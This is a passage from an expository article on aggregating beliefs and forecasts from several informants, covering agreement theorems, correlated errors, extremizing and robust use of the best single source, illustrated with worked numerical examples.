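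People can reach common knowledge by talking, though it may take several rounds. In another of Liang's examples, the state is a number from 1 to 9, all equally likely, and Bob and Carly each report the probability that it is 3 or 4. Bob learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the state, and Carly learns which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} does. If the state is 1, Bob reports 1/3 and Carly reports 1/2. Neither learns anything new from the other's report, so they both repeat their own. But if Bob had known that the state was in {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from Carly's first report that it was 4, and his second report would have been 1. Since he reports 1/3 again, Carly learns that the state is in {1, 2, 3} and lowers her probability to 1/3.

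*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person has finitely many possible pieces of information. According to Liang, it takes fewer steps than the number of pieces of information one person could have plus the number the other could have. Bob and Carly end up with the belief they would have had if they had shared their evidence directly. The two nurses do not, because they agree on 1/2 from the start and their reports reveal nothing, however often they repeat them.

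Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that such failures have probability zero. In the four-state example, if the probabilities of the states change slightly, to 0.251, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.249, the first informant reports 50.1 percent when the state is in {1, 2} and 49.9 percent when it is in {3, 4}. The second informant can then tell which pair contains the state and work out the answer. But the failure returns if the informants round to whole percentages, because they both report 50 percent again. Even with exact reports, they have to know the prior precisely enough to interpret a difference of a fifth of a percentage point.

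An observer cannot tell from a transcript that a conversation has finished. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, construct a case in which two people take turns stating a probability, giving 1/4 four times in all before jumping to 3/4. Each repetition rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite sequence of stated beliefs could come from two rational people, unless one expresses certainty and the other does not immediately agree.

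### When agreement leaves nothing out

Mossel and colleagues show that false consensus is impossible if the state has two values and the signals are conditionally independent. In that case, if the informants' beliefs are common knowledge, the belief they share is the one they would hold after seeing every private signal, regardless of how they reached agreement.

To see why, let *Z*ᵢ be informant *i*'s log-likelihood ratio and let *Z* be the sum over all the informants. With an even prior, the pooled belief is 1/(1 + e^(−*Z*)). Consider only the cases in which the informants agree on a particular belief *X*. Informant *i* knows her own *Z*ᵢ and still believes *X*, so the pooled belief must equal *X* on average whatever *Z*ᵢ is. Each *Z*ᵢ is therefore uncorrelated with the pooled belief, and so is their sum, *Z*. But the pooled belief is an increasing function of *Z*, so the two would be positively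 correlated if *Z* varied. *Z* is therefore constant once *X* is fixed, and the pooled belief equals *X*.

The proof needs independence because it treats the pooled log-odds as the sum of the individual ones. For the nurses, every *Z*ᵢ is zero, so the sum is zero, but the pooled evidence gives certainty.

This theorem is useful to an observer who arrives after the informants have talked. If she knows that their signals were conditionally independent and that they talked until their beliefs were common knowledge, she can learn everything they knew about the state from their final shared belief, even if they exchanged only rough summaries. An observer who hears everyone's initial belief doesn't need the theorem, since she can add up the log-likelihood ratios herself.

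Mossel and colleagues also consider informants whose log-likelihood ratios are uncorrelated given the state, but not necessarily independent. Agreement then doesn't guarantee that the informants have fully pooled their information, but their agreed choice is wrong with probability at most 4*D*/(*n* + *D*), where *n* is the number of informants and *D* measures how noisy each signal is. For two-valued signals that are right 60 percent of the time, *D* is 24, so a thousand informants who agree are wrong at most 9.4 percent of the time. If their signals were fully independent, they would be wrong less than one time in a billion.

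Real conversations usually stop before agreement is exact. Kong and Schoenebeck use *mutual information* to measure the evidence that remains unshared. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the state, in bits. Suppose that, given everything said so far, each of *n* informants' private evidence is worth at most ε bits on its own. If the signals are conditionally independent, all the remaining evidence together is worth at most *n*ε bits, because one informant's evidence never makes another's more valuable on average. With ten informants and ε = 0.01, that is at most a tenth of a bit. Without conditional independence the bound can fail, as it does for the nurses, whose evidence is worth nothing separately and a full bit together. If informants take turns stating their exact beliefs about a yes-or-no question, they reach this near-agreement within 2/ε rounds, however much evidence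 they started with.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove a similar result for other measures of closeness, including squared distance, when the informants' evidence has diminishing returns. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) weakens Aumann's assumption and bounds how far apart two beliefs can be when they are only approximately common information. Such a bound doesn't protect the observer from false consensus, because the nurses' beliefs are identical.

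Informants may also have reasons to keep quiet. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a prediction market that pays people for improving its forecast, where Alice can trade both before and after Bob. Revealing everything immediately is an equilibrium strategy for Alice if their signals are conditionally independent. If the signals are like the two coins, waiting until Bob has revealed his is an equilibrium strategy for her, because her signal earns her nothing before then.

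### What a yes-or-no choice hides

An observer who sees only actions learns less than one who hears beliefs, even if the signals are conditionally independent, because an informant who is 51 percent sure and one who is 90 percent sure may make the same choice. We can calculate how much information the observer loses when there are many weak Gaussian signals.

Take the Gaussian signals from the previous section, and let all *n* informants have the same noise, with standard deviation σ. An observer who hears their beliefs is then right with probability Φ(√*T*), where *T* = *n*/σ². Suppose instead that each informant only names the more likely state. When σ is large, each is right with probability

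*p* = Φ(1/σ) ≈ 1/2 + 1/(σ√(2π)),

because the normal density at zero is 1/√(2π). The informants are equally accurate, so the observer should follow the majority. Count +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The total has mean *n*(2*p* − 1), which is about (*n*/σ)√(2/π), and its standard deviation is about √*n*. The majority is right when the total is positive, which for large *n* has probability of about

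Φ((√*n*/σ)√(2/π)) = Φ(√(2*T*/π)).

Seeing choices instead of beliefs therefore has the same effect as multiplying *T* by 2/π, or about 0.64. The observer loses 36 percent of the information, and she needs about 157 choices to learn as much as she would from 100 beliefs. If σ = 10, each informant is right 54 percent of the time. With 100 such informants, the observer is right 84 percent of the time if she hears their beliefs and about 79 percent if she sees only their choices.

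### More than two options

Giving the informants more options can recover much of the loss. If they can choose between a strong yes, a weak yes, a weak no and a strong no, the observer keeps up to 88 percent of the information. She can't do worse than with a plain yes or no, because she can always ignore the difference between strong and weak.

Adding a middle option such as "wait" is riskier, because it puts weak yeses and weak noes together. Suppose informants choose it when their signal is within *c* standard deviations of zero. For weak signals, the share of the information that their choices keep is

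2φ(*c*)²/(1 − Φ(*c*)),

where φ is the normal density. With *c* = 0 there is no middle option and the share is 2/π. It reaches a maximum of 81 percent when *c* is about 0.61. In the example with σ = 10, this means that informants wait when their belief is between 47 and 53 percent. If they wait whenever it is between 40 and 60 percent, nearly all of them wait, and the share drops to about 25 percent. The observer would then learn more if waiting were not allowed.

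An action can reveal a belief exactly. Mossel and Tamuz consider informants who choose a number *a* between 0 and 1 and receive a payoff of 1 − (*a* − *S*)², where the state *S* is 0 or 1. An informant with belief *P* does best by choosing *a* = *P*, so her action is as informative as a belief report. If she instead receives a payoff only for choosing the right state, her action is her belief rounded to 0 or 1.

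People can agree on what to do without having pooled what they know, because their actions reveal so little of it. Mossel and colleagues imagine a "Senate" of 100 people whose private signals are each right two times in three. The senators share their signals and announce a choice, and everyone else follows it because one more signal of that strength is not enough to overturn it. All the actions are identical and common knowledge, but the signals of everyone outside the Senate go unused. With a Senate of three, the population would be right only 74 percent of the time, however large it was.

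This can't happen in large groups with unbounded signals, because some outsiders would have evidence strong enough to disagree with the Senate. If everyone still agrees, the probability that they are right tends to one as the group grows. For the unbounded signal in the first section, whose densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, Mossel and Tamuz's bound implies that 10,000 people whose agreed choice is common knowledge are wrong at most about 2 percent of the time.

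### Overruling a unanimous recommendation

*On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) shows that when every adviser individually recommends the same action, the best choice for the group may still be a different one, even if the members want the same thing and pool their information perfectly.

Suppose three doctors each have a signal about whether a patient has a disease that half of such patients have. Each signal is right 70 percent of the time, and the signals are independent given whether the patient has the disease. Each doctor can recommend no treatment, a low dose of a drug or a full dose.

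| Option | Payoff if ill | Payoff if well | Expected payoff at 70% | Expected payoff at 92.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low dose | 7 | −5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Full dose | 10 | −20 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

If a doctor's signal indicates the disease, the doctor is 70 percent sure the patient has it and recommends the low dose. If all three doctors receive that signal, the combined odds of disease are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 92.7 percent. The group should choose the full dose, although no doctor recommended it. An observer who saw only the recommendations could reach the same conclusion, because a doctor with the opposite signal would have recommended no treatment.

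Sometimes the recommendations don't contain enough information for this. In the operation example from the first section, a doctor with a single signal would advise against operating whatever the signal was. If two doctors both found signs of illness, they would together be sure enough to operate, but an observer who heard only their advice would have no reason to operate.

Suppose there are two states and two actions, the advisers' signals are conditionally independent, and acting is worthwhile when the probability of the state that favours it is above a threshold *t*. If *t* is at least as high as the prior, the advisers' combined evidence cannot overturn a unanimous recommendation to act, because each adviser has evidence in favour and the combined evidence is stronger still. If *t* is no higher than the prior, the combined evidence cannot overturn a unanimous recommendation not to act,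 for the same reason. When *t* equals the prior, as it does for someone who just wants to guess right from even odds, neither recommendation can be overturned. In the operation example, the prior was 50 percent and the threshold was 80 percent, so the combined evidence could overturn unanimous advice to hold back but not unanimous advice to operate.

Sobel shows more generally that if the signals can be correlated in any way, essentially any combination of individual recommendations and group decision is consistent with rational behaviour. For an extreme case, suppose the nurses in the blood-type example had to name a number, with a penalty equal to its squared distance from +1 for a match or −1 for a mismatch. Each nurse alone would always recommend 0, while the two together would always choose +1 or −1.

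Sobel considers problems in which the signals run from low to high and a higher signal always calls for a higher action. Even when the signals are conditionally independent, almost any single combination of recommendations and decision is possible, so one surprising decision doesn't prove that a group has made a mistake. Several decisions together might, because if every member's recommendation is at least as high in one case as in another, the group's decision must be at least as high too.

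Sobel shows that *group polarization*, the tendency of groups to decide on something more extreme than their members' average position, could come from sensible pooling of evidence, contrary to the view that it is a sign of faulty reasoning. Psychologists have observed polarization in many experiments since the 1960s. Sobel doesn't show that sensible pooling caused it in those experiments, because the participants receive standardized information and he has to assume that they interpret it differently.

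## Averaging and correlated errors

When a question has a numerical answer, such as how fast an economy will grow next year, the usual way to combine several people's answers is to average them. Satopää notes in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that central banks average forecasts of inflation and output, and financial websites average analysts' forecasts of company earnings.

Statisticians usually score such estimates by squared error, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. The *mean squared error* is the expected value of the squared error. For an *unbiased* informant, whose errors average zero, it equals the variance of the errors.

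### Better than a random informant

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine an observer who finds three forecasts of American economic growth: 3.5, 1.5 and −1 percent. If growth turns out to be 2 percent, the squared errors are 2.25, 0.25 and 9, and picking one forecast at random gives an expected squared error of 3.83. The average of the forecasts, 1.33 percent, has a squared error of 0.44.

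This is no accident. For any numbers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ with average *ȳ*, and any truth *y*,

(*y* − *ȳ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² − (1/*n*²) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of informants. The first term on the right is the expected squared error of a random pick, and the second measures how much the informants disagree. In the example it is 3.39, which accounts for the whole difference. The average is therefore never worse than a random pick, and it is strictly better whenever any two informants disagree. The identity is plain arithmetic, so it holds even if the informants are biased or have copied each other. (Majority votes have no such guarantee, since a vote can be less accurate than the average voter.)

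However, the forecast of 1.5 percent has a squared error of 0.25, lower than the average's 0.44. The identity compares the average with the typical informant, and the best informant may be much more accurate than the typical one.

### Two independent estimates

Suppose two unbiased informants have independent errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the first informant is the better one. The error of the plain average is half the sum of their errors, so its variance is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. This is less than σ₁² only if

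σ₂² < 3σ₁².

If the worse informant's variance is more than three times the better one's, the observer should ignore the worse informant rather than take a plain average.

She can do better than either with unequal weights. If she gives the first estimate weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the variance is *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂². The best weights are proportional to 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂², and they reduce the variance to

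σ₁² × σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The fraction is always below one, so combining the reports always improves on following the best informant. A second informant could never help if the reports were symmetric two-valued verdicts, but with numerical reports the observer can move part of the way toward the second report.

If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, for example, the plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better informant's 1. The best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, give a variance of 0.8. The observer doesn't have to get them exactly right. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that, for independent unbiased estimates, any weights between equal weights and the best ones are more accurate than equal weights. That result only compares weights with the plain average, though. To beat the better informant in this example, the observer has to give that informant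 a weight above 0.6.

### Correlated errors

Two economists who use the same data will often be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the combination becomes

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂.

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969 and tried the method on forecasts of airline passenger numbers (*The Combination of Forecasts*, reprinted 2010). Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea of combining estimates back to Laplace, who derived a formula for two estimates in 1818 but concluded that he could not use it without knowing how the errors were distributed.

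Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

*w*\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Putting this back into the variance and subtracting the result from σ₁² gives the observer's gain over the better informant:

gain = σ₁²(σ₁ − ρσ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The numerator is a square, so the gain is never negative. It is zero exactly when ρ = σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. The table uses standard deviations of 1 and 2, so this ratio is 0.5.

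| Correlation of errors | Best weight on worse informant | Variance with best weights | Variance of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.15 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two errors is uncorrelated with the better informant's error, as if the worse informant had taken the better informant's estimate and added unrelated noise. If the errors are normally distributed, the worse report is exactly a garbling of the better one, and an observer who already has the better report can learn nothing from the worse one.

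Above a correlation of 0.5, the worse informant becomes useful again, but with a negative weight, because the two informants tend to err in the same direction, the worse one by more. With perfect correlation, the worse informant's error is always twice the better one's. If the truth is 100 and the better informant says 103, the worse one says 106, and the observer can recover the truth by doubling the better estimate and subtracting the worse one. With the same reports but a correlation of 0.8, she should move from 103 away from the worse estimate by a third of the difference between the two, to 102. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) describe this as a correction for joint over- or underestimation, which can put the combined forecast outside the range of the individual ones.

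This correction is fragile when the informants are about equally good. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the best weight on the worse informant is −0.375, which reduces the variance by less than 2 percent compared with following the better informant alone. If the standard deviations were actually equal, the best weights would be equal, and using −0.375 would make the observer less accurate than either informant alone. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that most studies rule out negative weights, and Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations did poorly in early comparisons.

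Correlation also affects whom the observer should consult. Suppose the best informant's errors have a variance of 1. Adding a second informant who is just as good, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first informant's, lowers the variance of the best combination to 0.9. Adding an independent informant with twice the standard deviation instead lowers it to 0.8. Negatively correlated errors help even more because they tend to cancel. The Economics Network gives an example with error variances of 2 and 12 and a negative correlation, in which the best combination has a variance of 0.77. With uncorrelated errors, it would be 1.71.

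### The effective number of informants

Now take *n* unbiased informants whose errors all have variance σ² and whose errors have the same correlation ρ for every pair. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

An average of *m* independent informants of the same quality would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent informants the group is worth:

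*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Clemen and Winkler (1985) introduced this quantity, the *effective number* of informants, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If ρ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 5 informants | 10 informants | 100 informants | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
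| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because each informant's error behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part. Averaging removes the private parts but not the shared part. Unequal weights don't help, because these informants are interchangeable.

An expert from outside the group can therefore be more accurate than the group's average, no matter how large the group is. If ρ is 0.3, an expert whose errors have half the standard deviation of each member's has an error variance of 0.25σ², while the average's never falls below 0.3σ². The observer can still improve accuracy by combining the expert's report with the group's average if the expert's errors are independent of the group's.

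Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that adding another correlated expert usually helps very little. This is partly true of independent experts too. Whatever the correlation, averaging *n* informants achieves 1 − 1/*n* of the reduction in variance that averaging an unlimited number would, so three informants achieve two-thirds of it. Correlation makes the total possible reduction smaller. Clemen's review mentions a study in which most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts, as we would expect at any correlation below one.

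The formula needs the correlation between informants' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their forecasts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and studies in economics, medicine and sport have found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Putting 0.60 into the formula would make the 13 people equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. But good forecasters agree partly because they are all following the same truth. If the truth varied from case to case with 1.5 times the variance of the errors, forecasts with completely independent errors would also have a correlation of 0.60, and the 13 people would be equivalent to 13 independent forecasters.

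### When a crowd is wise

Informants can also be biased, and averaging does not remove a bias that they share. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, give a condition that allows for both bias and correlation. They let the crowd's estimate be any weighted average of its members' estimates *X*ᵢ, with non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to one. They compare it with the estimate of one member, picked at random with probabilities *p*ᵢ that need not be equal. The crowd is *wise* if its mean squared error is no higher than that of the person picked. If member *i*'s estimates average μᵢ and the truth *Y* averages μ, this is the case when

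(Σ *w*ᵢμᵢ − μ)² + Var(Σ *w*ᵢ*X*ᵢ) − 2 Σ *w*ᵢ Cov(*X*ᵢ, *Y*) ≤ Σ *p*ᵢ[(μᵢ − μ)² + Var(*X*ᵢ) − 2 Cov(*X*ᵢ, *Y*)].

On each side, the first term is squared bias, the second is how much the estimates vary, and the third is how closely they follow the truth. Suitable weights always exist, because an observer can weight each member by the probability of picking that member.

Suppose five informants have independent errors with a variance of 1. One is unbiased, and the other four each overestimate by 2 on average. The plain average of their reports is too high by 1.6 on average and has a mean squared error of 2.76. This is better than following an informant chosen at random, which gives an error of 4.2, but worse than following the unbiased informant, which gives an error of 1. If two of the biased informants underestimated by 2 instead, the biases would cancel and the average would have a mean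 squared error of 0.2, one fifth of the unbiased informant's.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which the information given to participants increased their biases. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but they were better than the individuals' predictions. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable to selecting the single best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. An observer who knows which informant is best falls under this exception. With non-negative weights and two unbiased informants, she gains from averaging only if the correlation of their errors is below σ₁/σ₂.

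### Forecasts that already contain the prior

All these calculations treat a report as the truth plus an error independent of the truth, like a thermometer reading. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call this the measurement-error framework and consider it implausible for people's forecasts. It would mean that every forecaster could perceive the ideal forecast with only small errors.

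They propose a *partial-information* model instead. Each forecaster knows some part of the available evidence, which may overlap with what others know, and reports the correct probability given that part. Forecasters then disagree because they know different things. The model has two benchmarks. The first is the forecast that someone with all their evidence would make, and the second is the best forecast an observer can make from their reports. For the two nurses who each know one blood type, the first benchmark is certainty and the second is a probability of 1/2.

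Forecasters in this model are *calibrated*, which means that events they give a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. Satopää proves that averaging calibrated forecasts wastes information. In the example, one doctor has seen only a patient's MRI scan and another only a blood test, and each puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 90 percent. Any average of the two forecasts, including the median, is also 90 percent, but someone who had seen both tests would be more confident.

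A more informed calibrated forecast varies more from case to case, because a forecaster with no evidence always reports the prior and one with more evidence moves further from it. So a combination that used all the information in the reports would vary at least as much as each report. But the standard deviation of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the standard deviations. If the forecasts differ, an average that gives them all positive weight varies less than the most variable of them, which means it cannot have used all the information.

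Wallis (2011) calculates the loss in *Combining Forecasts*, using a model that goes back to Granger. Every analyst sees the same public signal and one private signal, and combines them in the best way. If there are ten analysts and each signal has an independent error with a variance of 1, each analyst gives the public signal a weight of one half and has a mean squared error of 0.5. The average of their forecasts has an error of 0.275, but someone who had all eleven signals could reduce it to 0.09. The average does worse because it still gives half its weight to the public signal, when the best weight would be one-eleventh.

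An observer who knows the public signal can correct this by multiplying the average by 1.82 and subtracting 0.82 times the public signal. Her forecast is then as accurate as that of the person with all eleven signals. Because the analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an average of their forecasts can never be more accurate than the average of two independent analysts' forecasts. Her corrected forecast is equivalent to 5.5 independent analysts because she can identify the error the original forecasts share and remove most of it.

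The improvement can be much smaller in practice. Wallis describes a study by Crowe that applied a similar correction to published averages of economic growth forecasts, using a model estimated for 38 countries. The correction would have reduced the typical error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5 percent.

### Pushing the average away from the prior

Forecasters call such corrections *extremizing*. In its simplest form, the observer starts at the prior mean μ and moves *d* times as far as the average report does:

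estimate = μ + *d*(*ȳ* − μ).

With *d* = 1 this is the plain average. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Two people each see a different flip. If both see heads, each should estimate the probability of heads at 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would estimate 3/4. The average has moved 1/6 from the prior of 1/2 when it should have moved 1/4, so the right factor is 1.5.

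We can work out the best factor for any group of calibrated forecasters. The factor that minimises the mean squared error is Cov(*Y*, *ȳ*)/Var(*ȳ*), as in an ordinary regression. Calibration implies that each forecast's covariance with the truth equals that forecast's own variance, so

*d*\* = (average variance of the forecasts)/(variance of the average forecast).

This is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the forecasts are always identical. If they all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of *r*, then *d*\* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). This has the same form as the formula for the effective number, but here *r* is the correlation between the forecasts, not between their errors. In the coin example, *r* is 1/3, so *d*\* is 1.5 for two people and 2.5 for ten.

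The mean squared error rises with the square of the distance between *d* and *d*\*, so extremizing improves on the plain average only if *d* is between 1 and 2*d*\* − 1. If *d* is more than 2*d*\*, the observer would do better to report the prior. If the two people had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be the right answer, any extremizing would make it worse, and a factor above 2 would be worse than having no informants. Extremizing also makes the answer worse when informants are overconfident enough. If each person who saw heads in separate flips reported 5/6, the average would already be too extreme, and the observer should move it toward the prior with a factor of 0.75.

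The observer also has to know which direction to move the average. Satopää and colleagues describe extremizing as moving a probability towards the nearer of 0 and 1, and they cite evidence that this has improved forecasts of international events. That is the right direction if the prior is 1/2, but it may be wrong otherwise. If the example of the two doctors is changed so that 95 percent of such patients are healthy, a report of a 90 percent probability of health is evidence of illness. If the tests are also conditionally independent, the probability of health given both reports is 81 percent, so moving from 90 percent towards 100 would be a mistake. If only half of such patients are healthy, the probability given the same two reports is nearly 99 percent.

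### When evidence has diminishing returns

Neyman and Roughgarden ask how much an observer is guaranteed to gain from averaging her informants' reports when she knows neither how good the informants are nor how their evidence overlaps. They measure the value of an estimate by how much it reduces the mean squared error relative to the prior, and divide this by the value of all the informants' evidence combined. The result is the share of the available value that the estimate captures, with 1 meaning all of it.

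She can't be sure of capturing anything unless she knows something about the evidence. For the two private coin flips of the previous section, the share is zero. The flips are *complements*, because each is worthless without the other. Signals are *informational substitutes* if they have diminishing returns. In the weak version of this condition, an informant's signal never adds more value to a larger collection than to a smaller collection contained in it.

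Under weak substitutes, the values of *n* informants' separate forecasts add up to at least the value of all their evidence. An observer who picks an informant at random can therefore expect at least 1/*n* of that value. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no method can guarantee more. In their example, a number *r* from 1 to *n* is drawn at random and announced. Any *r* informants together could reconstruct the answer, but a smaller group would know nothing about it. Each extra informant adds the same value on average, so the weak condition holds. But every informant reports the prior unless *r* is 1, which happens with probability 1/*n*.

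Their stronger condition, *projective substitutes*, rules out such puzzles. Let *Y*(B) be the estimate that a group B would make from its members' signals, and let *Y*(B | A) be another group A's best prediction of that estimate. The condition is that for all groups A and B and every informant *i*,

E[(*Y*(B) − *Y*(B | A))²] ≥ E[(*Y*(B + *i*) − *Y*(B + *i* | A + *i*))²].

In words, telling both groups one more informant's signal never makes it harder for A to predict what B thinks.

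Under this condition, the plain average captures a share of at least about 1.866/*n* when *n* is large, nearly twice the guarantee for a randomly chosen informant. The proof starts from the averaging identity. If the informants' forecasts differ a lot, averaging them greatly reduces the error. If the forecasts are similar, the condition implies that each one is fairly accurate. An observer who also knows the prior can raise the guarantee to about 2.598/*n* by extremizing the average. The extremizing factor rises from 1.29 for two informants towards √3, or about 1.73, for many.

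| Informants | Random informant | Plain average | Extremized average | Limit for any method without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 36% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 27% |

The shares fall as the group grows because the observer must use one rule for very different cases. She should extremize by a factor of *n* when the signals are independent and normal and their sum is the answer, but not at all when the signals are identical, so a moderate factor is a compromise.

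These guarantees compare the average with the pooled evidence and do not imply that the average beats the best informant. Suppose one of five informants knows the answer and the other four know nothing and report the prior. This case satisfies the condition for projective substitutes. The plain average moves a fifth of the way from the prior to the truth and captures 36 percent of the value. Extremizing by the recommended factor of 1.53 raises that share to 52 percent. An observer who knew which informant had the answer could capture all of the value by following that informant.

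## When the correlation between informants is unknown

The weights in the previous section depend on how closely the informants' errors are related, and an observer often can't find that out. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) considers a patient who takes tests for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A positive result is ten times as likely for people who have the disease, so it raises the probability to about 1 percent. If a second test of the same quality is also positive, and the tests are conditionally independent, the probability rises to about 9 percent. But it could still be 1 percent if both tests react to the same harmless condition, or 100 percent if no healthy person tests positive on both.

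Separate studies of the two tests cannot measure the correlation between them, and a joint study needs far more data. Ten yes-or-no tests have only ten false positive rates but 1,024 possible patterns of results, and each further test doubles the number of patterns.

De Oliveira and colleagues ask what an observer should do if she knows how good each source is on its own but nothing about how the sources are correlated. She considers every correlation that fits the sources' separate records, and she judges a strategy by what it would earn under the least favourable one. Her best guarantee is

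*V* = max over strategies σ of [min over joint distributions *P* of E(payoff of σ under *P*)],

and a strategy that achieves it is *robustly optimal*.

### One drug and two symptoms

Their main example is the choice from the first section of whom to treat with a Covid drug. The drug is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, and the two diseases are equally common. Treating everyone who coughs (90 percent of Covid patients and 50 percent of flu patients) yields 8.5 on average. Treating everyone without a fever (50 percent of Covid patients and 10 percent of flu patients) yields 6.5. Neither figure depends on how the symptoms are correlated.

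If the observer assumes that the symptoms are conditionally independent, she puts the odds of Covid at 9 to 1 for a patient with only a cough, 1 to 9 for a patient with only a fever, and 1 to 1 for a patient with both symptoms or neither. The drug is worth giving when the probability of Covid is above 40 percent, so she treats everyone except patients with only a fever.

This rule differs from the cough rule only in its treatment of patients with neither symptom. Let *x* be the share of Covid patients who have neither symptom and *y* the share of flu patients who have neither. Treating these patients changes the average payoff by

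15*x* − 10*y*.

If the informants are independent, both shares are 5 percent, so the observer gains 0.25 and earns 8.75. But the separate studies imply only that each share is between 0 and 10 percent. If *x* is 0 and *y* is 10 percent, she loses 1 and earns 7.5. If *x* is 10 percent and *y* is 0, she gains 1.5 and earns 10.

The cough rule therefore has a better guarantee than the rule based on independence, and De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better guarantee. Whenever there are two states and two actions, following the best source alone is robustly optimal. If one source is strictly the best and every signal can occur in both states, any strategy that uses another source has a lower guarantee.

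The result also applies to panels of doctors. If three doctors are right 70, 65 and 65 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 74.1 percent of the time. If their mistakes can be correlated in any way, the majority could be right anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of the time. The doctors' error rates are 30, 35 and 35 percent, which add up to 100, so it's possible that exactly one doctor is wrong in every case and the majority is always right. But the mistakes could also always come in pairs, so that two doctors are wrong in half the cases and the majority is wrong half the time. The best doctor is right 70 percent of the time either way.

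### Why the best source is enough

The theorem is easy to see when one source is a garbling of another, because the weaker source might then add nothing to the stronger one. But neither symptom is a garbling of the other, so seeing both is always strictly more informative than seeing one. Surprisingly, the extra information may still be useless for the decision.

We can see why by describing each strategy with two numbers: *a*, the probability that the observer treats a Covid patient, and *b*, the probability that she treats a flu patient. Her expected payoff is 15*a* − 10*b*. Using only the cough, she can treat nobody, which gives the point (*a*, *b*) = (0, 0), everybody (1, 1), those who cough (0.9, 0.5) or those who don't (0.1, 0.5). By randomising, she can also reach any point in between, so her feasible set is a parallelogram. The fever gives another parallelogram, with corners at (0,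 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9).

If she sees both symptoms, she can reach every point in either parallelogram and every mixture of such points. Together these make up the convex hull of the two shapes. With most correlations she can reach other points too, but with this one she cannot:

| Symptoms | Covid patients | Flu patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cough only | 50% | 10% |
| Cough and fever | 40% | 40% |
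| Fever only | 10% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

With two states, such a correlation exists for any collection of sources. De Oliveira and colleagues show that the convex hull is the feasible set of a single imaginary source. The hull contains the feasible set of each real source, so by Blackwell's theorem each real source is a garbling of the imaginary one. We can therefore draw one signal from the imaginary source and scramble it separately to produce each real source's signal. Each real source then has the right record, and together they reveal no more than the imaginary source does.

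The last step relies on the payoff being linear in *a* and *b*. A linear function on a convex shape with corners reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner of the hull is a corner of one of the original shapes. Under this correlation, then, the observer can do no better than using the best single source. No strategy can guarantee more than it earns under this correlation, so no guarantee can exceed the best source's payoff.

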